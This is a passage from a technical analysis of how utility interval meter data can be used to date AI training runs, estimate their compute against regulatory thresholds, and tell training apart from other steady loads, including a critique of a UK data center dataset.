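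where Δ is the actual rise minus the allowance, *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, and both are in units of the noise. When the load has not risen at all, Δ is (0 − 1) ÷ 3, or −0.333, and *b* is 15 ÷ 3 + 1.166 = 6.166. The formula gives

*L* = (e^4.11 − 4.11 − 1) ÷ 0.222 ≈ 251 readings

At 96 readings a day, the test for a 2 MW rise would raise a false alarm about every 2.6 days, or 16 times in a six-week run. If the analyst also tests for falls, the two tests together would raise a false alarm every 1.3 days. For a real 2 MW rise, the formula gives a detection delay of 14 readings, close to the simple estimate of 15.

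Doubling the threshold to 30 MW makes false alarms much rarer, at one every 80 days, and roughly doubles the delay to 29 readings, a little over seven hours. For someone watching the load live, the longer delay would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms, but it doesn't matter to someone studying a stored record.

With the 10 MW settings, the formula puts false alarms thousands of years apart, but that figure is only a rough estimate. R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, the manual page for a statistics program, lists published values for comparison. In one case the published average is 117.4 readings between false alarms and the formula gives 118.6, an error of 1%. In another, where false alarms are rarer, the published average is 1,963 and the formula gives 2,073, an error of 6%. The error probably grows further at the 10 MW settings, but even a large error would leave false alarms too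 rare to matter. The formula's other assumption, that each reading's noise is independent of the last, matters much more.

### Locating several changes in a stored record

The cumulative-sum test suits a series that is still arriving. When the whole record is available, the analyst can compare every possible date. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) describes a method for a single change that tests each position in turn and chooses the one where two average levels, one before and one after, fit the data best. The difference between the two averages is the estimated size of the change.

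A run produces at least two changes in the record, and faults add more. The usual method is to divide the record into segments, each with its own average, and choose the division that gives the lowest sum of two terms. One is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and their segment's average, which gets smaller as segments are added. The other is a fixed penalty for each change point.

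For example, six readings might be 20, 21, 19, 100, 99 and 101 MW. With one segment, the average is 60 MW and the squared differences from it add up to 9,604. With a change after the third reading, the segment averages are 20 and 100 MW and the squared differences add up to 4. A common penalty for each change is 2*σ*² ln *n*, where *σ* is the noise and *n* is the number of readings. If *σ* is 3 MW, the penalty is about 32. One change therefore lowers the total, including the penalty, from 9,604 to 36. Another change would add 32 and remove at most 4, so the method stops at one.

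The number of possible divisions doubles with each extra reading, so a computer can't try them all. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, build on an older shortcut. If the last change in the first *s* readings comes after reading *t*, the lowest total for the first *s* readings is the lowest total for the first *t*, plus the cost of one segment from *t* + 1 to *s*, plus one penalty. The computer works forward through the record, and for each *s* it tries every earlier *t* and keeps the best. Their addition, PELT, drops any *t* that can't be the best choice for any later *s*, which makes the search much faster without changing the answer. The extra speed hardly matters for ten weeks of 15-minute readings, but it helps with years of five-minute data.

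An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single split, then splits each part again, and stops when no split reduces the squared differences by more than the penalty. It is faster still but can miss a short job in a long record. For example, in ten weeks of readings (6,720 of them) with 3 MW of noise, the penalty is 159 per change. If a job in the middle raises the load by 5 MW for one day, marking both its start and its end reduces the squared differences by about 2,370, far more than the combined penalty of 317. Marking only one end reduces them by about 33, less than the penalty for one change. Binary segmentation tests one split at a time, so it would usually stop without finding the job. Either method would find a six-week run at 80 MW above the idle level.

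The choice of stopping rule can matter as much as the search. In *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) simulated a series that switched between two levels every ten readings, with noise half the size of the step. One common rule found no changes, although they were fairly obvious by eye. Another found 19, the correct number, and placed most of them exactly. With 15-minute readings, those switches would be two and a half hours apart. The first rule works better when changes are rare, so an analyst might use it to find a long run and the second for a site that switches between short jobs all day.

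### When the noise is correlated

Successive readings of data center load are correlated, but all these calculations assume they are independent. A warm afternoon raises a dozen readings in a row, and a small background job may raise them for a whole day. Training slowdowns can also persist, sometimes for a whole job, according to work that Kimpson and colleagues cite.

Correlated noise tends to keep readings on one side of the average for hours, as a small real change would. The cumulative-sum test adds up a run of high readings and raises a false alarm, and a segmentation method puts a change point at each end of the run.

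Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe a correction that multiplies the penalty by

*c* = 1 + 2(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + *ρ*₃ + …)

where *ρ*₁ is the correlation between neighboring readings, *ρ*₂ the correlation between readings two apart, and so on. If half of any deviation carries over to the next reading, the correlations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They add up to 1, so *c* is 3. Over long periods, 3 MW of such noise behaves like independent noise of 3 × √3 = 5.2 MW. Putting 5.2 MW into Siegmund's formula for the 2 MW test gives a false alarm about every 30 readings. That is a rough substitution, but it suggests about three false alarms a day instead of one every 2.6 days.

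The next table shows the smallest change in load worth marking in the ten-week record, assuming the load later returns to its earlier level.

| How long the shift lasts | Independent noise | Correlated noise (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 MW | 31 MW |
| 1 hour | 9 MW | 15 MW |
| 1 day | 1.8 MW | 3.2 MW |
| 1 week | 0.7 MW | 1.3 MW |

The correction is meant for segments much longer than the correlation lasts, so the last column is probably too cautious for the shortest shifts.

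Correlation can also lead analysts to underestimate the noise. They often estimate it from the differences between neighboring readings, because a few large steps hardly affect those differences. But correlation makes neighboring readings more alike, so the differences are too small. With a correlation of 0.5, this method would put 3 MW of noise at 2.1 MW. The penalty depends on the square of the noise, so it would be half what it should be. If the analyst also forgot to multiply it by 3 to account for correlation, it would be a sixth of what it should be.

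Even weak correlation between neighboring readings can lead to too many detected changes. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz analyzed measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where each change in level marks a new layer of rock. The correlation between neighboring readings was only about 0.14, yet the default penalty produced 32 change points where about 13 looked right by eye. Increasing the penalty removed some of the extra change points but still left too many. They recommend trying a range of penalties and plotting the quality of the fit against the number of changes. In their example, the fit improved quickly up to 11 changes and slowly after that, so they chose 11.

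When the number of changes was fixed at 13, two different methods agreed on almost all the locations. The paper concludes that the number of changes is harder to estimate than their locations. This is encouraging for dating a run, because someone looking for one large rise and one large fall already knows roughly how many changes to expect.

*Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l₁ filtering method* (2025) tested detection methods on 1,000 simulated random walks with no real change points. PELT reported about 19 change points in nearly every series, and the paper's two alternatives averaged about 4 and 6. This is an extreme case because a random walk has no normal level to return to, while a data center's load usually does. The test also used a fixed PELT penalty of 1. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) covers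 milder cases, with correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its method worked well under weak correlation, but strong correlation added false change points and made the confidence intervals unreliable.

An analyst can measure these errors at a given site. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz advise trying a method on data with no changes, and on simulated data that resemble the real series. For a data center, that could mean taking several quiet weeks from the site's record, adding an artificial step at a known time, and running the whole procedure. After a few hundred repetitions with steps at different times, the spread of the estimated dates around the true ones would show how far to trust the date estimated for the real run.

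### Joining the changes into a run

To group change points into runs, the analyst needs a rule for when a drop in load is only a pause. In the earlier example, a run began at noon on 2 March and ended at noon on 13 April. If the 12-hour fault on 9 April lasted from 06:00 to 18:00, and the invented readings for 5 March are left out, the method should report four changes: up on 2 March, down and up again on 9 April, and down on 13 April. One rule would treat a drop as a pause if the load returns to within 5 MW of its earlier level in less than 48 hours. Under that rule, the four changes form a single run with a half-day interruption.

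The 48-hour limit is a judgment, and it can be wrong in either direction. A run that stops for four days while engineers replace a failed transformer would count as two runs, while two unrelated jobs that use the same servers a day apart would count as one. If changing the limit from 12 hours to a week changes the answer, it is better to report both results.

At first, a failure looks the same as the end of a run. Someone who downloaded the data at noon on 9 April would have seen a steady load of 100 MW, a sharp fall to 20 MW at 06:00 and six hours with no recovery, and might well have dated the end of the run to that morning. The run had four more days to go. With a 48-hour rule, any stop in the last two days of a record is provisional. Waiting longer doesn't settle every case. If an operator gave up on a run after a fault, the record would show when the computing ended but not that the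 run was unfinished.

Tests before a run can make its start less clear than its end. Suppose the operator had run a six-hour stress test on Friday 27 February and a full-scale trial of the training job all day on Saturday. The rule that joined the record across the 9 April fault would also join the trial to the run, because only 36 hours separate them, and it could join the stress test too. The run would then seem to start three days early. A tighter tolerance on the load might exclude the stress test, since Latif and colleagues found that a stress test drew about 6% more power than language model training. It could not exclude the trial, which would use the same power as the run. Even the operator's staff might disagree about whether Saturday's job was a trial or the first day of the run.

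Gradual ramps cause a different problem because the segmentation method assumes that the load moves in steps. If an operator brings servers into a job steadily over four days, raising the load from 20 to 100 MW, the method approximates the slope with a staircase. With the ten-week penalty of 159, the optimal staircase has about 14 steps of roughly 6 MW each, none of which is the start of the run. It is more honest to give two dates, one for when the load first left its old level and one for when it reached the new one.

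### Timing a step within an interval

When the load does change sharply, the readings can date the change more finely than the length of the interval. Suppose the load is 40 MW before a step and 90 MW after it, and the reading for 14:00 to 14:15 is 65 MW. The site must have spent part of the interval at each level. The share of the interval after the step is

(65 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.5

The step therefore came at the midpoint, 14:07:30. A reading of 80 MW would mean that 0.8 of the interval came after the step and put the step three minutes in, at 14:03.

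For a 50 MW step, an error of 3 MW in the middle reading shifts the estimated time by 3/50 of the 15-minute interval, or 54 seconds. The same error shifts it by 34 seconds for an 80 MW step and by four and a half minutes for a 10 MW step. The clock adds up to 45 seconds of error for meters that Texas utilities read. For a large step, the combined error is about a minute. The averages before and after the step add very little error if each covers several hours of steady load.

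The calculation assumes that power rises in a single, instantaneous step. A steady ramp from 40 MW at 14:00 to 90 MW at 14:15 would also average 65 MW, but 14:07:30 would then be the middle of the ramp. If the ramp covers more than one interval, the analyst can add the shares from each. Readings of 50 and 75 MW between the same two levels give shares of 0.2 and 0.7, which total 0.9 intervals, or 13.5 minutes. Counting back from 14:30, the end of the second interval, gives an equivalent step time of 14:16:30.

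This method fails when the step is not much larger than the noise, because no single reading then clearly belongs between the two levels. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) proves that the uncertainty in the position of a change grows with the inverse square of its size, and that no method can avoid this. The uncertainty is therefore 25 times as large for a 2 MW step as for a 10 MW step. With 3 MW of noise, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval for the 2 MW step of about nine readings, or a little over two hours, multiplied by a constant that depends on the method. Correlated noise would widen the interval.

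The timing of a large step is thus rarely the main source of doubt about when a run began. Meter data might date the jump to within a minute, but the trial on Saturday leaves the start of the run uncertain by two days.

### From energy to accelerator-hours

Once the run has dates, the readings also give its energy. A run that adds 50 MW for 40 days uses

50 MW × 40 × 24 hours = 48,000 MWh, or 48 GWh

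This figure is quite reliable as a measure of energy. An error of one day in the start date changes it by 1.2 GWh, or 2.5%, and the meter's error is usually below 1%. If on-site generators or batteries supplied part of the load, the delivery-point total would be too low.

The number of chips depends on how much of the site's power each one accounts for. Latif and colleagues' server drew 7.92 kW in language model training, or 0.99 kW for each of its eight H100 GPUs. With 10% to 20% added for cooling and electrical losses, each GPU accounts for about 1.1 to 1.2 kW at the delivery point. At that rate, 48 GWh would supply 40 to 44 million GPU-hours, or 42,000 to 46,000 GPUs running throughout the 960 hours. Including power for the network and storage would lower the estimate somewhat.

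This assumes that the 50 MW is the total power of the servers in the run. If an analyst has instead measured the rise above the idle level, the calculation must leave out the power the servers were already drawing before the run began. The same server used 1.86 kW when idle, so training added only 6.06 kW, or 0.76 kW per GPU. A rise of 50 MW then corresponds to 55,000 to 60,000 GPUs, about 30% more than in the first calculation. If the operator had switched on new servers just before the run, the first calculation would be right. The reactive readings might help tell these cases apart at some sites.

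Using the server's 10.2 kW rating instead of its measured power would give only about 31 million accelerator-hours at the higher cooling allowance.

### From accelerator-hours to operations

Laws that regulate large AI models usually set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. To convert accelerator-hours to operations, the analyst needs the chip's peak speed and its utilization, meaning the share of that peak it achieves. GPU monitoring software reports a different utilization figure, which mostly shows whether the chip was busy. Latif and colleagues recorded an average of 93% on that measure for the language model.

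The table assumes 30% to 50% utilization and two kinds of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the newer H100. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The table assumes that an A100 accounts for 0.8 kW of site power and that an H100 performs about 1,000 trillion such operations a second.

| Chip | Accelerator-hours in 48 GWh | Operations at 30% of peak | Operations at 50% of peak |
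|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 60 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 | 40 to 44 million | 4.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 to 7.9 × 10²⁵ |

The same energy could therefore have powered anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of four. Knowing the chip type narrows the range to less than a factor of two.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A US executive order also temporarily required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Under the table's assumptions, the example run would fall between the European and Californian thresholds.

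The second conclusion is less secure. At 40% utilization, H100s would need about 79 GWh, or 66 days at 50 MW, to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and A100s would need about 178 GWh. A chip that performed 1.7 times as many operations per unit of energy as the H100 would reach the threshold within the original 48 GWh. Chips have kept improving since the H100, and Meta's 150 MW data center already uses a later generation, so reaching a fixed number of operations takes less energy each time operators replace their hardware.

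Both laws also count all the computing used to train a model, while the meter covers only one site. A developer might train a model in several runs or at several data centers. The 48 GWh might also include failed attempts and experiments that did not contribute to a finished model.

Energy can be a poor measure of computation even when nobody is hiding anything. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, each time with 200 passes through the same data. The run that processed 512 images per step used 123 kWh, and the run that processed 4,096 per step used 30 kWh. Both runs did nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but the first took five times as long, with its GPUs much less busy.

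Kimpson and colleagues' 2026 paper examines the harder case in which the operator may not cooperate. In their model, the energy at the meter is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus overhead such as cooling and idle power. Because the meter records only the total, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

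They measured these ranges on A100 GPUs and calculated how much undeclared computation a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was slightly more than the whole machine could have performed in the same period using the declared number format. This is an upper bound, because it combines extremes that a real workload might not reach together. An inspector who had more information and could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions could reduce the figure to about 6% of the machine's capacity under the strictest assumptions.

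If those ratios also held for the H100 example, where the machines could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 40 days at full speed, the operations left unaccounted for would exceed California's threshold in the worst case. In the strictest case, they would total about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter, so a more accurate billing meter would not reduce either figure.

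## Whether a steady load is training

The estimates of accelerators and operations hold only if the load was a training run. An interval series can show that a site stayed near 100 MW for six weeks, but other work can produce the same plateau. Common alternatives include inference for users, batch inference, many small training jobs, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and hardware testing. To tell them apart, an analyst with billing data can look at daily and weekly cycles, the load factor, the response to weather, and how sharply the load starts and stops.

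### What else can hold a load for weeks

Inference is the best-documented alternative to training. Mughees and colleagues write that it needs about as much power as training but follows users' activity, so the load has daily and weekly cycles and jumps when an event brings extra requests. Average power may also differ. In their simulated sites, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that inference averages half of peak power, while their training settings imply about 90%.

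Batch inference has no such link to users. A company might have a model label a billion stored images and, with nobody waiting for the answers, run its servers at full speed day and night until the job is done. The load would rise within minutes, stay level for weeks and then drop. An operator could also flatten the load of an ordinary inference site by giving batch jobs to servers that would otherwise be idle overnight.

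A site can also train models constantly without hosting a large run. Suppose it has room for 100 jobs of 1 MW each, and each slot is busy 90% of the time, independently of the others. The load averages 90 MW with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) × 1 MW = 3 MW, the same as the noise in the earlier dating examples. If the site instead had room for four jobs of 25 MW, the standard deviation would be 15 MW and an analyst could pick out individual jobs. A hundred small jobs therefore produce a load that looks more like one large run than four big jobs do.

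Supercomputers for climate or physics research usually have a queue of waiting jobs, which keeps their load high at all hours. A single very large simulation can be especially hard to distinguish from training, because it also runs its processors in step and saves checkpoints.

Cryptocurrency mines repeat one simple calculation around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Many are therefore about the size of the example training site. A miner who switches off for an hour loses little more than that hour's income, so mines can respond to power prices. Where part of the bill depends on demand at the system's summer peaks, as at TNMP in Texas, a load that drops on several of the hottest afternoons is probably more likely to be a mine than a training run.

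Before most large runs, operators test new servers at full power to find faulty parts, a process called burn-in. Burn-in can produce a very flat load with a sharp start. But it usually moves through a building in stages as servers arrive, and each stage should be much shorter than a six-week run.

The table shows the expected pattern of each kind of work in 15-minute readings. The first two rows are based on published descriptions, and the others are inferences from how operators schedule the work.

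| Work | Daily and weekly cycle | Load factor while it lasts | Start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | Little, apart from cooling | Very high, except during faults | Sharp |
| Inference for users | Clear, unless the servers are full | Moderate to high | Gradual |
| Batch inference | Little | Very high | Sharp |
| Many small training jobs | Little, if jobs are waiting | High | Gradual |
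| Scientific computing | Little, if jobs are waiting | High | Gradual, except for one very large job |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Little, with dips when power is expensive | Very high | Sharp |
| Hardware testing | None | Very high | Sharp, in stages |

The table has no column for weather because the response to weather hardly differs among the seven kinds of work. Chips turn almost all their power into heat whatever they are calculating, so 80 MW of inference needs about as much cooling as 80 MW of training in the same building. The response to weather depends mainly on the cooling plant. It could show that a new load gives off heat on the site, which would help to rule out something like a large battery charging, but all seven kinds of work give off heat.

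Interruptions may be more useful. One fault can stop an entire synchronized run, which would lower the example site's load by 80 MW for a few hours. At the site with a hundred independent jobs, the same fault would stop one job and lower the load by 1 MW. Several deep drops, each followed by a return to exactly the old level, would suggest one large job rather than many small ones. But a power supply or cooling failure would stop every job in a building at once, so the analyst would need maintenance records or the meter's event log to rule that out. A run with no faults would leave no drops to examine.

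### Load factors from models and from real sites

The most specific published load factors come from a model. Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, studied how much data center load a local network could accept. Few detailed public measurements separate one kind of AI work from another, so they used a load-profile tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to generate a year of artificial data for each kind of site. They then picked one weekday from each year and divided its 24 hourly values by the highest of them. The average of the results is the load factor.

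Fatima and Li calculated load factors of 98.68% for training, 95.38% for mixed use and 92.28% for inference. These are model outputs for three chosen days (13 May, 27 August and 19 December), not findings that Berkeley Lab published about real data centers. All three days are weekdays, so the profiles leave out the weekend drop that would be one of the clearest signs of inference.

The tool's settings affect the load factor as much as the kind of work does. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) reports two annual profiles that the same tool generated for a site with mixed training and inference. With a nearly flat daily pattern, the load averaged 83.3 MW and peaked at 87.9 MW, a load factor of 94.7%. With a business-hours pattern, it averaged 84.3 MW and peaked at 99.6 MW, a load factor of 84.7%. The load factors differ by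 ten points even though the work was nominally the same, whereas training and inference differ by about six points in the weekday profiles.

Figures for real data centers are lower. Bertolacini and colleagues put the typical load factor at 80% to 90%, against 30% to 40% for homes. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) models Europe's power system using two profiles from historical data on very large data centers. Its text gives load factors of 67% for the UK profile and 52% for the US one, but a figure caption gives 60% and 45%.

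| Profile | Load factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one weekday | 98.7% | Model (Fatima and Li) |
| Mixed use, one weekday | 95.4% | Model (Fatima and Li) |
| Inference, one weekday | 92.3% | Model (Fatima and Li) |
| Mixed use, one year, flat pattern | 94.7% | Model (Butt and colleagues) |
| Mixed use, one year, business-hours pattern | 84.7% | Model (Butt and colleagues) |
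| Data centers in general | 80% to 90% | Typical range (Bertolacini and colleagues) |
| Large UK data centers | 60% or 67% | Historical data (Hemmati and colleagues) |
| Large US data centers | 45% or 52% | Historical data (Hemmati and colleagues) |

Annual and daily load factors measure different things, so the gap does not show that the models are wrong. A site that grew steadily from 50 to 100 MW during a year would have an annual load factor of about 75% even if its load were perfectly flat every day. The example site, which draws 20 MW when idle and ran at 100 MW for six weeks, would average 29 MW over the year. That gives an annual load factor of 29%, lower than a typical home's, even though the site hosted a clear example of a training run.

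Even within the run, the load factor depends on the length of the interval and the number of days covered. Suppose the load averages 100 MW and the 15-minute readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 MW. The highest of a day's 96 readings will be about 107.5 MW, so the load factor is 93%, barely above the 92.3% for artificial inference. If the analyst averages the same readings into hours, and the noise is independent, the highest of the 24 values will be about 103 MW and the load factor 97%. Over the six weeks, the highest 15-minute reading will be nearly 111 MW, so the load factor falls to about 90%. A single short stress test could lower it further. A site's load factor is therefore comparable with a published one only if both use the same interval and the same number of days.

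### Measuring the daily cycle directly

The load factor depends on a single peak, whereas a daily cycle shows up in every reading. If the daily pattern is roughly a sine wave and the load factor is *L*, the swing from the lowest to the highest point, as a share of average load, is

2 × (1 ÷ *L* − 1)

For a site averaging 100 MW, the artificial weekday profiles then imply a swing of about 17 MW for inference, 10 MW for mixed use and 3 MW for training. Cooling alone could account for most of the training swing. At the 0.2 MW per degree assumed in the earlier weather example, a 10-degree difference between afternoon and night adds 2 MW.

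Six weeks of readings are enough to measure a swing of this size. An analyst can average the daytime and nighttime readings separately, about 2,000 of each. With 3 MW of independent noise, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is about 0.1 MW. Correlated noise would raise it, but to less than 0.2 MW. The same calculation works for comparing weekdays with weekends, though there are fewer weekend readings.

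A clear daily cycle is good evidence that users' requests make up much of the load. Its absence is weaker evidence of training, because inference can be flat as well. In facility simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, which did not include cooling, requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., and the load followed them. When the servers were busy about 80% of the time, however, the load was steadier because it often stayed at its ceiling, and service was worse. An operator short of chips might accept the longer waits. A site that serves several continents would also have a smaller daily cycle, since some of its users are always awake.

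Sites that mix training and inference fall in between. If a 100 MW site devotes 80 MW to a training run and 20 MW to inference, its daily swing would be about 5 MW, with a little over 3 MW from inference and perhaps 2 MW from cooling. An inference site with most of its servers full could show the same daily swing.

Comparing a site with its own past avoids some of this trouble. Suppose a site averages 60 MW with a 10 MW daily swing, then jumps to 100 MW with a 3 MW swing. If the operator had simply added new work alongside the old, the swing should not have shrunk. A steady load must have displaced part of the inference, and a training run is one of the more likely candidates, along with batch inference.

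The utility may also have a customer forecast to compare with the readings. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that utilities often rely on load profiles from the customer when they assess a large new connection, and that regulators increasingly require them. If a customer forecast a strong daily cycle and then drew a flat 100 MW, either its plans changed or its forecast was wrong. The utility could ask the customer about the difference, but the forecast is not a measurement of the load.

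### The UK Power Networks data

Real interval readings for a large group of data centers are public in Britain. UK Power Networks, which runs local electricity networks in London and the south-east and east of England, publishes half-hourly load profiles for data centers from 1 January 2023 onward. Its staff identified more than 100 operating sites from their own records and outside sources, matched each site to its meters, and retrieved the half-hourly readings from outside data providers.

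For each half hour, the company publishes a site's load as a percentage of its maximum import capacity, the most power the customer has booked, rather than the load itself. If a site has more than one meter, the company adds up the loads and the bookings before dividing. A site with loads of 12 and 18 MVA on two meters, and bookings of 40 and 20 MVA, would appear as 30 ÷ 60 = 50%. The company removes sites that stayed at 0% all year and leaves out bad readings. The only other details it gives for each remaining site are the voltage level and whether, in its view, the owner uses the building itself or rents space to others.

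UK Power Networks' earlier description, for calendar year 2024, stated that both load and booking were in kVA, but its formula defined the load as active power in kW. In the current description, the company calculates apparent power from the active and reactive readings and divides it by a booking in kVA, so the units are consistent. The Greater London Authority's *Data Centre Profiles*, a listing dated 30 July 2026 on the UK government's data site, also gives load and booking in kVA.

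The old and new formulas give slightly different results, which can create a false step in the data. At a power factor of 0.95, a 45 MW load is 47.4 MVA, so a site with a 100 MVA booking would appear at 45% under the old formula and 47.4% under the new one. An analyst who joined an old file to a new one could find a rise of 2.4 percentage points at every such site on the same date, although no load had changed.

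A share of booked capacity is also different from a load factor. A site with a flat load of 20 MVA and a booking of 100 MVA appears at 20%, but its load factor is 100%. If the booking stayed the same, the analyst can still recover the load factor by dividing the site's average percentage by its highest, because the booking cancels out. The analyst cannot recover the size of the load from the percentages. A jump from 20% to 80% could be 0.6 MVA at a small site or 60 MVA at a large one, and the analyst cannot check which because the sites are anonymous.

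A change in the booking could look like a change in load, but the two would affect the daily swing differently. Suppose a site averages 40% of its booking, with a daily swing of 4 percentage points. If the customer doubles its booking, the average falls to 20% and the swing to 2 points, because the same load is divided by a booking twice as large. If a training run ends instead and the site's other work continues, the average might also fall to 20%, but the swing would stay close to 4 points. An analyst who has the series for a single site can therefore often tell the two apart.

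Booking changes may not appear in the series at all. UK Power Networks describes the booking as static data that it takes from its internal systems and reviews quarterly. The published method does not make clear whether it applies the latest booking to every year since 2023 or uses the booking in force at the time. If it applies the latest one throughout, a new booking would rescale a site's whole history and leave no step on the day it took effect. Otherwise, the series would show a step on that day.

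Planners have used the data in a more condensed form. *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility* (2026) took a high-percentile profile that the company derives from at least ten sites in each category, averaged the half-hourly values into hourly ones, and scaled the result to a forecast of 37 TWh a year for British data centers in 2035. This works for studying whether the country will have enough power plants, but not for dating a training run, because a run at one site might not change a percentile taken across ten or more sites.

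### Reading training into the peaks

*Data dive*, a 2026 article in the British technology magazine Computer Weekly, interpreted the same dataset. It covers almost 5.4 million half-hourly values up to April 2026 from 96 sites: 12 at extra-high voltage, 60 at high voltage and 24 at low voltage. The company's figure of more than 100 sites may include some that it removed or added later. On average, sites used just over 20% of their booked capacity, while the extra-high-voltage sites, generally the largest, used only 12%.

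The article links peaks in mid-2024 to the arrival of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. It suggests that spikes in late 2024 "likely represent the initiation of large-scale training runs". It attributes a jagged series of peaks from November 2025 to initial model training on the UK's first clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If these interpretations are right, they would be the first public identifications of training runs in billing-meter data.

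The article's other findings make that doubtful. It warns that its chart shows a ratio, which a new booking can change, and it attributes the fall in the autumn of 2023 to customers booking more capacity before their chips arrived. It reports that in early 2026 companies were rushing to get ahead of a "use it or lose it" rule from Ofgem, the energy regulator. A site that gave up half its booking would double its percentage without using more power, and the rule falls within the period of the Blackwell peaks. The explanations based on bookings hold only if the dataset applies each new booking from the date it took effect.

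The article charts the sites in three groups by voltage level, which makes individual events hard to recognize. Suppose one of the 12 extra-high-voltage sites has booked 50 MVA and starts a 16 MW run, about the size of the one that trained Llama 3 405B. Its load as a percentage of booked capacity rises by about 32 points, but if each site counts equally, the group average rises by only 2.7. Now suppose another of the 12 sites, with a load of 25 MVA, cuts its booking from 100 to 50 MVA. Its percentage goes from 25% to 50%, and the group average rises by 2.1 points. The two events would look nearly the same size on the chart.

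The shape of the peaks is also a problem for the article's explanation. The article attributes the late-2024 spikes to thousands of GPUs drawing power in step, and contrasts them with the steadier load of an earlier generation of chips. But these synchronized swings happen about once a second, so a half-hour average removes nearly all of them, and a continuous run should look like a plateau. Jagged peaks in a group average are more likely to come from several sites starting and stopping work, from tests, or from changes in bookings. The article itself mentions the burn-in of new servers, which would be likely in the first months after a cluster is switched on.

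Its account of summer 2025 is much more convincing. The percentages for low-voltage sites rose sharply in July and August, and weather records show heatwaves, including 35.8°C in Kent on 1 July. The article explains that small sites with older air conditioning may use two or three times as much power for cooling in such weather. If a site had 100 kW of computing and 40 kW of cooling, doubling the cooling would raise its load by 29%. The magazine could compare these readings with dated temperature records. For the late-2024 spikes, it has the approximate dates of chip deliveries, but no developer, model or start date for any run.

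One of its examples also seems to be in the wrong place. It names a site in Slough among those that added capacity in late 2023, but Slough is in Berkshire, which is outside the area the article lists for UK Power Networks.

The site-level series would support a better test. An analyst could run the change-point method on each of the 12 extra-high-voltage sites, discard steps in which the daily swing shrank in proportion to the average, and keep plateaus that lasted for weeks with almost no daily cycle. These plateaus would be candidate training runs, but confirming any of them would require the site names, which UK Power Networks has not made public.

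### No readings with known run dates

None of the studies discussed here compares a site's billing readings with the known dates of its training runs, though a utility or a developer may have done so privately. Latif et al. and Vercellino et al. knew when their jobs ran but metered no more than 16 servers. Kimpson et al. tested their iteration-cycle detector on simulated power data. The British dataset contains real meter readings from many sites but no training run dates.

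A matched study would need a developer to supply the start and stop times of past runs and a utility to supply the meter readings, with the analyst working from the readings alone. Even a small study could be useful. If the analyst found all of 20 runs, the true detection rate would very probably be above 86%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. The study would also need sites that were not training, because the rate of false flags matters just as much. If none of 60 such sites triggered a flag, the true rate of false flags would very probably be below 5%.

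The result would depend largely on how those 60 sites were chosen. Offices would be easy to tell from a training site, while a mix of saturated inference sites, mines and supercomputers would make the test realistic. Without such a study, nobody can give a measured error rate for the judgment that a particular plateau was a training run.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has a test based on a high load factor, no daily cycle and a sharp start. It flags 95% of the sites that are training and 20% of the sites that are not. The analyst applies it to 100 large sites, 5 of which are training. On average, the test flags

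0.95 × 5 = 4.75 training sites and 0.20 × 95 = 19 others.

Only 4.75 of the 23.75 flagged sites, or one in five, are training sites. The test is fairly accurate, but sites that could be falsely flagged outnumber training sites 19 to 1. If only one of the 96 British sites were training, the same test would flag about 20 of them, and about one flag in 21 would be correct.

A site without a flag is much easier to interpret. On average, the test leaves 76.25 of the 100 sites unflagged, and 0.25 of these are training, or about one in 300.

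Making the test more sensitive would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if it caught all five training sites, only 5 of 24 flags, or 21%, would be correct. Reducing false flags would help much more.

| Non-training sites flagged | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.75 | 20% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 5.7 | 83% |

Repeating the test every month would not reduce the false flags much either. Repetition tends to remove false alarms caused by random noise, but a cryptocurrency mine with a flat load in March will probably have one in April too. Adding more features from the same readings has a similar limit. If a second test were as good as the first and independent of it, a site flagged by both would have a 54% chance of being a training site. But a high load factor and a missing daily cycle reflect nearly the same property of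 the load, so a site that triggers one will usually trigger the other.

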